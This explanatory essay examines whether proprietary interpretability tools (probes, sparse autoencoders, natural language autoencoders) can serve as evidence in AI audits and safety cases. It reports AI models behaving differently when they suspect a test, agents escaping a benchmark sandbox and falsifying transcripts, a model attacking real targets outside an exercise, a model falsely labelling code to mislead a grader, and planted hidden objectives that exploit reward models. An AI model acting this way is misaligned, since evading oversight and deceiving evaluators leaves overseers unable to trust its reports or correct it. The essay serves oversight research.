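# Should proprietary interpretability tools be trusted as evidence in AI oversight?

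## What are these tools, and when do they count as evidence?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between the input text and the output text. An interpretability tool is software that reads a model's internal numbers so that researchers can say what the model represents or why it acts as it does. Much of this work began as basic science. Developers of large AI models now also use the tools to support claims about safety, and often nobody outside the company can run or inspect them. Auditors, regulators and courts then have to decide whether to accept as evidence a result they cannot reproduce.

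Suppose a developer writes, shortly before releasing a model, "We read the model's activations and found no hidden goal." Developers do make claims like this. To believe it, a reader would need to know what activations are, which ones the developer read, whether the tool would have detected a hidden goal if there had been one, how the developer distinguished a goal from noise, and whether it tried several other tools first. The developer may have good answers. But if the tool is closed, the reader has to take them on trust. A closed tool is one whose supplier withholds its code, weights, data or settings from the people who are asked to rely on its results.

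### What the tools read

A large language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. To process a text, the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers per token into another, until the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. The lists in between are called activations, and the model computes them afresh for each text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, points out that no human designs the mechanisms inside the model. Developers design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

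Activations are attractive as evidence because they might show something that the model's answers leave out. But they are unlabeled lists of numbers, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people cannot interpret them in raw form. A conversation of 10,000 tokens in a model with 80 layers produces 800,000 of these lists, each thousands of numbers long, and some tools need far too much compute to run on all of them. Their tool reads a single layer, somewhere past the middle of the model, and writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. So people who report having read a model's activations will often have read only a selection that somebody chose.

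### The main kinds of tool

An investigator can start with a concept, such as deceit, and look for something in the network that corresponds to it, or she can take the network apart first and then try to work out what the parts do. Sharkey and colleagues use this distinction to sort the field's methods.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, chosen in advance, from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, records the activations for both, and fits a set of coefficients *w* and an offset *b* that separate them. For a new activation *h*, the usual linear probe computes the score *w*·*h* + *b* and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. The whole tool is a few thousand numbers, so it needs little computation. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security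 Institute, the British government's AI testing body, notes that developers are starting to use probes in production, while more advanced methods remain experimental. A probe's main weakness is that it learns a correlation in its training examples, which may not be what the model acts on. If all the deceitful training texts came from crime novels, for example, the probe may have learned to recognise crime novels rather than deceit.

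Sparse autoencoders start from the network. Researchers had hoped to read single neurons and found that many of them respond to several unrelated things; one famous neuron in an image model reacted both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components from a large learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ, with nearly all of the *a*'s equal to zero.

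Ideally, each component *d* stands for one concept, but training does not supply the names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the naming procedure, in which a person or another model looks at the inputs on which a component is most active and notes what they have in common. A statement like "the deception component stayed silent" is therefore true only if a number stayed near zero and the component was named correctly. The dictionary may also lack a component for the concept that matters.

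Some researchers think the second network is unnecessary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons and that a network's own neurons are mostly legible. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) build detectors directly from neurons, without extra training or labelled examples. If this work holds up, it would help outsiders a little, because suppliers that use these methods would have no dictionary to keep secret.

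Circuit discovery is the search for the components that jointly produce a behaviour. An attribution graph maps these components for a single prompt. Its nodes are components, and its arrows show the estimated contribution of each component to the next ones and finally to the output. The graph comes closer than a probe to explaining why the model did something, but it is hard to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the outputs of both sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs as complex objects that trained researchers must interpret carefully.

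A newer family of tools puts activations into words. The oldest and simplest, the logit lens, sends an activation from the middle of the model straight to the model's output stage and lists the words that come out. The Jacobian lens, refined by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, is a more recent way to read out the concepts that a middle layer represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a lightly retrained copy of the target model (the model under examination) that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and another that rebuilds the activation from that text. Non-specialists can read the output of activation oracles and NLAs, which is an advantage over a graph. The risk is that they may mistake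 another model's fluent English for the target model's own account of itself, and Anthropic says that NLA explanations can be wrong.

### What a supplier can keep back

People talk about proprietary tools as if a tool either were or weren't one. It is more useful to ask which pieces are missing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define white-box access as full access to a system, including its weights and activations, and they list further things a developer may share or withhold, such as code, training data and the findings of internal tests. Their list concerns the AI system. An interpretability tool is an extra piece of software with code, weights and data of its own, so the same questions come up a second time. Behind the claim about the hidden goal, a supplier could be withholding any of the following:

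- The target model. Without its weights outsiders cannot compute the activations, and even a fully published tool gives them nothing to run it on.
- The tool's code and weights. Outsiders then cannot repeat the reading, or try the tool on some other model where they already know the answer.
- The tool's training data. Nobody outside can spot the crime-novel problem.
- The settings and thresholds, including the choice of layer and tokens. Raise the threshold far enough and any probe falls silent.
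- The raw outputs. The reader gets a verdict in place of the scores, or two quoted explanations out of several thousand.
- The runs that the supplier did not report. Say a developer tries five tools, each of which catches a real hidden goal four times in five, and their misses are independent. The chance that at least one of the five stays silent about a goal that is really there is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A report that mentions only the silent tool would be accurate and badly misleading.

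A tool can be open in one respect and closed in another, as with NLAs. Anthropic has published the method, the training code and trained NLAs for several open models, which anyone can try on Neuronpedia, an outside platform that announced the collaboration in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026). But Anthropic's safety claims are about Claude, and the released NLAs read only open models. The reason for this gap is fairly innocent. Both halves of an NLA start out as copies of the target model, so publishing an NLA for Claude would come close to publishing Claude. Activation oracles have the same problem. Probes don't, and a company could print one in an appendix, but readers couldn't use it without the target model. Business customers already face this limit. *Rogue AI Agents* observes that a firm using a closed-weight model can inspect outputs, tool calls and logs but generally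 not activations, for which it must trust the provider.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams, but a tool can also come from an organization that didn't develop the model. Goodfire is a commercial vendor, FAR.AI is a research nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body. Any of these organizations might have a reason to keep a tool closed. A vendor may want to protect a method it sells, and an institute may worry that developers would train their models to pass a test they had seen.

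### Where the readings turn up

Most readers will meet such claims in a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks, usually at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages and covers biological and cyber risks, safeguards, alignment and general capabilities, with a section of white-box analyses. In the summary, which busy people will read, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. It adds a brief claim about the inside of this closed model, that interpretability analyses indicate Mythos 5 is aware of transgressing as it does so.

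*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. A safety case has four components. The objectives state what "safe enough" means; in the paper's sample sketch, this is a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and a board or a regulator uses it to make decisions. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

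A developer can report "we found no hidden goal" in a system card as one finding among hundreds, without further argument, but in a safety case it has to explain what conclusion follows from that finding and why the finding is enough to support it.

The reviewer may be an outside auditor, meaning a person or body independent of the developer that checks the developer's claims. Independence alone does little to help an auditor assess a closed tool. Even with white-box access to the target model, an auditor could build her own probe and still not know how the developer's probe works.

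### Counting a reading as evidence

Investigators can use a reading as a lead without treating it as proof. Suppose an NLA explanation suggests that a model is trying to please whoever grades its work. Engineers search the training data and find a batch that rewarded flattery. The batch is now the evidence, and anyone with access to the data can inspect it, so it hardly matters whether the tool was any good. A false lead wastes a few days. A reading used as proof has to be more reliable, because someone will rely on it without redoing the work. Anthropic mostly treats NLAs as a source of leads. Its researchers read the explanations for recurring themes and try to corroborate them by independent methods before fully trusting them.

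There is some disagreement about whether internal readings can ever do more than this. In reply to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post by Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, one commenter distinguished finding a deceptive AI from convincing other people that one has found it, and was somewhat sceptical that anything except behaviour would convince them. Another reader thought internal evidence could, because people would surely pay attention if a model writing a cake recipe turned out to be reasoning about complex bioengineering.

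Admission is also separate from weight. Admitting evidence means agreeing to consider it at all, which a court can refuse to do. Weight is how much the evidence should change the mind of the person considering it. Auditors and regulators often have no formal admission step, so for them nearly everything is a question of weight. It is consistent to admit a reading from a closed tool and then give it almost no weight.

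One standard measure of the weight of evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a result if the model has a hidden goal divided by the probability of the same result if it has none. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a tool flags 40% of models with a hidden goal and 1% of models without one, and a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. A flag has a ratio of 0.40/0.01 = 40, which raises the reader's estimate from 10% to about 82%. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61, which lowers the estimate only to about 6%. A flag from this tool is therefore much stronger evidence for a hidden goal than the absence of a flag is against one.

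These error rates are invented, but an outsider assessing a closed tool may have no better figures, and sometimes the supplier may not either. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says of AI monitoring in general that many techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

The asymmetry matters most for a clean result, a report that a tool looked for a problem and found none. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little". He argues that to show a model contains no machinery for deception, an investigator would have to know she hadn't just missed it, and it is unclear whether she would first need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. A full account of a network would resolve that worry, but the large teams have moved away from seeking one. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's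 group announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic toward monitoring and investigating incidents. This may well be the right choice for safety, but it means that clean results will keep coming from tools that cover only part of a model.

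This is a problem for safety cases, which need to establish that something is absent. Secrecy also matters more for clean results, because a positive finding usually gives outsiders something to follow up, such as a transcript or a batch of data, while a clean result leaves them with only the tool to rely on. A clean result can still be strong evidence. If the tool in the example caught 95% of hidden goals instead of 40%, a clean result would lower the reader's probability of a hidden goal from 10% to about 0.6%. So a reader should ask how often the tool catches a hidden goal that is really there, which somebody has to measure on models where the answer is known.

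## How do developers use closed tools in safety claims today?

Developers still base most of their claims about a model's safety on its observed behavior. They put the model in staged situations and record how often it misbehaves. They also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers now turn to activations mainly because both kinds of evidence have been getting weaker.

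### Why developers look inside

A staged test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere, and recent models often notice that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) covers a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's latest model. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. However, a model could consider this every time and still behave exactly as it would in real use.

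There is some evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a developer who saw only the 7% result would have greatly underestimated how often the model cheats without that line.

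Reading the chain of thought helps less than it used to, because models can do more of the work without writing it down. AISI gave models maths problems and didn't let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested earlier got beyond the six-minute level. In the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they anticipated. Lindsey reports the same trend inside Anthropic, where Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning.

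AI agents can also falsify written records. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke out of the environments meant to contain them and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, mostly from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that METR found the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

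A model's activations are presumably harder to fake than its written output, because the model doesn't produce them for a reader. This is a reason to use them as evidence even when the tool is closed.

### How an NLA turns numbers into sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder is a well-documented example. The company used it in the pre-release audits of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, before Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described it in May 2026.

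Take one activation *h* from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target model. The activation verbalizer, the half of the NLA that writes, receives a fixed prompt with a gap in it. The researchers insert *h* into the gap as if it were a word, and the verbalizer writes a few snippets of text, *z*, to describe it. The activation reconstructor, the half that rebuilds, never receives *h*. It takes *z* and produces its own list of numbers, AR(*z*). If the text captured what was in *h*, the two lists should be close, so training minimises the average squared distance between them, which is called the reconstruction loss:

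*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer writes descriptions and learns by trial and error, as training makes the ones that led to good reconstructions more likely.

A raw loss is hard to interpret, so the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs typically start at 0.3 to 0.4 after a preparatory stage and finish at 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in the activations is still lost when they are converted to text and back. An auditor can't tell from the score whether the lost information is unimportant or is what they were looking for.

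A high score also doesn't mean that any particular sentence is true. The loss doesn't require the text to be accurate, or even readable, as long as the reconstructor can use it. Training could therefore produce a private code between the two halves. To check, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score dropped only a little, which is decent evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

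The preparatory stage is more concerning. Without it the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the team first trained it on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They prompted Opus to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where a text breaks off. The researchers write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. A lawyer cross-examining an expert who relied on an NLA would probably raise this problem first.

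These concerns matter little when the tool only supplies a lead. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In one transcript, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any plausible cue for it. This made the team suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found matching examples.

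### Measuring a suspicion that the model doesn't voice

Claims about whether a model privately suspects a test are different, because there is no data file to search. In one of Anthropic's staged tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one run the model decides against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentions a test. The NLA explanations for the same run include the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Words like "suspect" and "aware" are shorthand for what the researchers observe, which is that the model's activations lead the verbalizer to write about tests.

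To calculate a rate from such phrases, the team picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and produced an NLA explanation for each. Another model then graded whether each explanation referred to an evaluation. The team counted a transcript as test-aware if at least one of its 50 explanations did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

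Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was 16% on a test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion there. In ordinary Claude.ai conversations from users who had opted in to training, it was under 1%. The measure also flagged two of 50 internal sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. Ten of 16 evaluations came out above 5%. In seven of those ten, the model voiced no suspicion, so a developer relying on its written reasoning would have recorded a rate of zero.

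Coding sessions are a fairer comparison for the coding tests than ordinary chat, but there were only 50 of them. Two were hits, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. The 26% result for SWE-bench looks clearly higher than that range, but the 16% result for destructive coding is only just above it, so the evidence there is weaker than the gap between 16% and "under 1%" suggests.

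The grader counted the explanation "Consistent with swebench task format" as a hit, but not "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code". A model can recognise a test's format without believing that it is being tested. Both of the marked Claude Code sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so there the tool may have picked up the topic rather than a suspicion of being tested.

The 50-token rule, which the researchers call arbitrary, can produce both false hits and misses. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one explanation in 200, independently each time. Then 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, of innocent transcripts would contain at least one false hit. The low rates in ordinary use suggest that the real error rate is far below one in 200, at least on ordinary text. If a suspicion shows up at only 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about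 60% of the time.

NLAs had also helped auditors in an auditing game, where the researchers knew what they had planted. But the team had no known answer against which to check a measurement of the model's suspicion. They therefore tested it roughly as a psychologist tests a new questionnaire, by changing things that ought to raise or lower the suspicion and checking whether the measurement changed accordingly.

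- They compared evaluations with real use. Suspicion should be higher in evaluations, and the measured rate mostly was.
- They steered the model. The team took the difference between its activations under a prompt stating that it was being tested and under a matched prompt without that statement. They then added this difference to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked. Adding it raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate on all six.
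- They made the tests more realistic. Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations, so that a multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just run a sample in the lab. The rate fell or stayed level on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

These results make it hard to believe that the NLA mentioned tests at random, but what exactly it detected is less certain. Benchmark questions have a recognizable format, and rewriting them removes it. A tool that responded only to the format would therefore have passed both the comparison with real use and the realism test. Steering is better evidence on this point because the wording of the prompt stays the same. But the researchers inserted the signal in that experiment, so it mainly shows that an NLA can read out an inserted signal.

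Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measurement and the model's suspicion that it is being evaluated move in the same direction. They warn readers not to treat a measured rate of, say, 20% as the share of cases in which the model really thinks it is being tested, and they advise using the figures to compare one test or condition with another. Anthropic's article for general readers makes the stronger claim that NLAs indicate Claude "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems". It does not warn that the figure is uncalibrated, so most people will see the number without that caveat.

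The blackmail test comes closest to offering a way to check the tool's results, because the model sometimes wrote its suspicion down. The NLA-based rate on this test was lower than the rate of voiced suspicion. Sampling explains part of the shortfall, since the written suspicion takes up a small region of a response thousands of tokens long. But the team also looked at tokens right beside the written suspicion, and the explanations there didn't express awareness either. If the tool can miss a suspicion that the model has just put into words, a clean result elsewhere is weak evidence that the model had no suspicion.

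The explanations also contain plain errors. One claimed that a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Another named a particular Korean chronicle that the text, which was about Korean historical records, didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training. Anyone who has the original text can catch these mistakes, but there is no text against which to check a claim about what the model was thinking. The researchers note that their findings on false claims cover only statements about the input.

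### What outsiders received

Anthropic released the training code, the NLAs for open models, and the prompt for the grader that decides what counts as awareness. An outsider with two eight-GPU machines could follow the recipe on Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, then repeat the steering and realism experiments on it. The main training stage for that model took a day and a half and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. If the experiments failed, the outsider would have good reason to doubt the figures for Claude.

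If they succeeded, she would know that the method can work, but she still couldn't check the 26% figure. For that she would need activations from Opus 4.6, the NLA that Anthropic trained on it, the transcripts, and the 50 tokens drawn from each transcript. The release includes none of these. Some of the reasons for leaving them out are legitimate, since the comparison transcripts contain users' conversations and a safety test becomes less useful once future models can train on it.

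Even the published NLAs differ somewhat from the ones Anthropic uses on Claude. For the open models, Anthropic drew half of the activations in the main training stage from chat data. For the Claude NLAs, about 95% of the data resembled general pretraining text, and the team did not give chat any extra weight. An error rate measured on the open versions may therefore not apply to the Claude versions. Outsiders may also lack access to both the NLA's reading and the behaviour it describes. In one demonstration, Opus 4.6 answered a request for an odd number with an even one because its instructions hinted that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers note that this doesn't appear to replicate through the public interface.

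In all these cases, employees of the company that built the model took the readings. A vendor such as Goodfire could sell a developer the same kind of reading, and outsiders would then have to ask two companies for access.

### In system cards and incident reports

One way to test how much a safety claim depends on a reading is to check whether the claim would hold without it. The claim about the Russian answers would still hold, because the faulty training data would remain as evidence. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview contains a case that depends partly on the reading. The model had instructions to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. Without them, the false label would still be visible in the code, and only the evidence of motive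 would be lost.

Other claims could not be made at all without readings from these tools, including the Mythos 5 card's finding that the model is aware of transgressing and nearly every claim about suspicions a model did not voice. Developers therefore rely on the readings most for claims about what a model knew or intended, where outsiders have the least evidence to check them against.

With Mythos 5.2, Anthropic made such readings a routine part of its automated behavioural audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure in that model's system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires the readings to connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it makes. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with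 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. If the tools and the judge stayed the same from model to model, the increase is probably more trustworthy than the 43% figure itself, for the same reason that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend comparisons.

cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of what this awareness does to the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The direction really is unclear. Fable 5.2 cheated less after a line in the prompt told it that it was in a benchmark, which suggests that test results make the model look better than it is. The older Mythos 5 points the other way. In a cybersecurity test run by AISI, it attempted an attack on real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets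 were simulated. A model like that might behave worse in a test than in real use. Without knowing which effect dominates, a reader can't tell whether the 43% should make her more worried about the model or merely less confident in the audit.

Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting that the model recognizes when it is being tested, because this weakens the company's own safety evidence, and people reasonably give more weight to statements that hurt the person making them. Still, the company rated the risk of misalignment as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but describes such assessments as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", in which the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. If that is right, no rule links the 43% to the "low" rating, and an outsider can't say whether 60% would have changed it.

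Developers also use internal evidence when they investigate incidents. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and lists two of Anthropic's published assessments as work in which the interpretability team invested heavily. One of them, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. To look for more, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Both steps searched only text. An NLA would produce around five million tokens of explanation for a single 10,000-token transcript, so for now it can only be used late, on a few transcripts that methods needing less compute have already selected.

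The other assessment, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covers the Mythos 5 attack, in which the model overstepped the bounds of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. AISI published its own investigation the same day. Järviniemi and colleagues reran the situation in simulation and studied the model's behaviour and reasoning. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This finding is about as serious as anything they could have added by reading the model's internals, and other evaluators with access to the model can try to reproduce it.

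According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the same situation because training had improved or because the models suspected an evaluation. A good measure of unvoiced suspicion would bear directly on this question, but a closed measure, which only one side can run, is unlikely to settle it for the other.

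The major inquiry into the OpenAI break-in used no evidence from the model's internals. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own 51 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and it was told by OpenAI that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. Henry thinks the internals went unread partly because the tools for analyzing an episode like this are still at an early stage. Without evidence from closed tools, the inquiry had to rely on transcripts that the agents had tried to edit.

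Evidence from a model's written reasoning also requires some trust in the developer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that companies' disclosures about how well outsiders can monitor their models' reasoning rest largely on the companies' own evaluations, and recommends a repeat audit with deeper access. A regulator who rejected all evidence from closed interpretability tools would still rely on the developer for much of the other evidence.

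Anthropic is modest about its tools. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that methods for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That assessment fits with using the tools to find leads and catch some of what other monitors miss. It fits less well with using them to measure test awareness, because when a model suspects a test and doesn't write it down, there is no primary method for the readings to supplement. The 43% figure in the latest system card depends entirely on these readings.

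## How accurate are the tools when the right answer is known?

Nobody can check whether Mythos 5.2 recognized a test in the transcripts that Anthropic flagged, so researchers measure a tool's accuracy on models built with known flaws. In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model and a second group investigates without knowing what the flaw is. The share of attempts that find the flaw is the detection rate, which is the closest measure the field has to an error rate.

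### A hidden objective

In the best-known game, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave human teams a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers, and this objective was to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Noticing that the model added chocolate to recipes was not enough to win, because a team had to find the objective behind the behavior.

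*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. But a result from only four teams is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), researchers replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers warn that these figures may be unrepresentative because they had used the game to develop the agent.

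Interpretability tools were key to winning, but their success depended on their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the fake documents. The tool may have been helping the agents search indirectly for the incriminating text. So an outsider who hears that agents won an auditing game with a closed tool still needs to know what its developers trained it on.

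The NLA version of the game removed this advantage. The team trained an NLA and a new sparse autoencoder on generic text only, and some of the agents couldn't search the flawed model's training data. Anthropic reports that under these conditions, agents with an NLA found the root cause 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for something like a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found NLA explanations that described it as a known reward model bias. The sparse autoencoder picked up individual biases but not the idea that connected them, and it didn't reliably help in any version of the game.

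This is good evidence that an NLA can recover a planted secret from activations, but weaker evidence of how often one would do so in a real audit, partly because the result depended on the layer. The team placed this NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on the same flawed model had located a feature for reward model bias. An NLA two-thirds of the way through, where the team also placed its NLA for Opus 4.6, mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would have no such earlier research to help her choose a layer.

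The agents also knew that the model was misaligned and only had to explain why. Claude Opus 4.6 graded their reports using a rubric to which the researchers had added a clause crediting evidence from the model's internals. The addition was fair because the old rubric gave such evidence too little credit, but it meant that the tool's developers helped define success. NLAs were not always useful. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they found the fake Oxford paper almost immediately, and the NLA was close to a distraction.

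### Asking the model instead

AuditBench tests tools on 56 flawed models, since results from one can't show whether a tool works in general. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the models on chats that demonstrate the behaviour and half on documents that describe it. They then trained all of them not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model and had at most one extra tool at a time. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

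The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not read any activations. The tool used a second model to write many varied openings. The target then continued them as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to withhold information.

Internal tools helped much less. On the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than without them. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Steering the target's activations toward honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have and the agent followed these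 false leads.

These averages include some successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent identified this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two tools that only prompted the model. Some of the failures were also due to the agent, which often received relevant evidence but failed to use it. A more capable agent or an experienced person might have done better with the same evidence.

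Some of the targets may also have been poor tests, since a tool can't fairly be blamed for missing a flaw that barely exists. In a preregistered check for *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which used smaller versions of the AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, only 7 of 13 clearly showed their planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and far more often than the unmodified model did. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all of their Llama models showed the behaviour more strongly than the original model, which is a lower bar.

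Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a cleaner comparison between internal tools and plain questioning in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to give yes-or-no answers according to a hidden rule. For example, a model might answer yes only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to explain it confidently using irrelevant facts, and a third got no training in explanation. An investigating agent saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the model's explanations or the output of one internal tool, and had to predict the rest.

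When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, methods that estimate how strongly each fact in the input influences the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. These three tools mostly identified which facts were in the input, but the agent needed to know which of those facts the model used.

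Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

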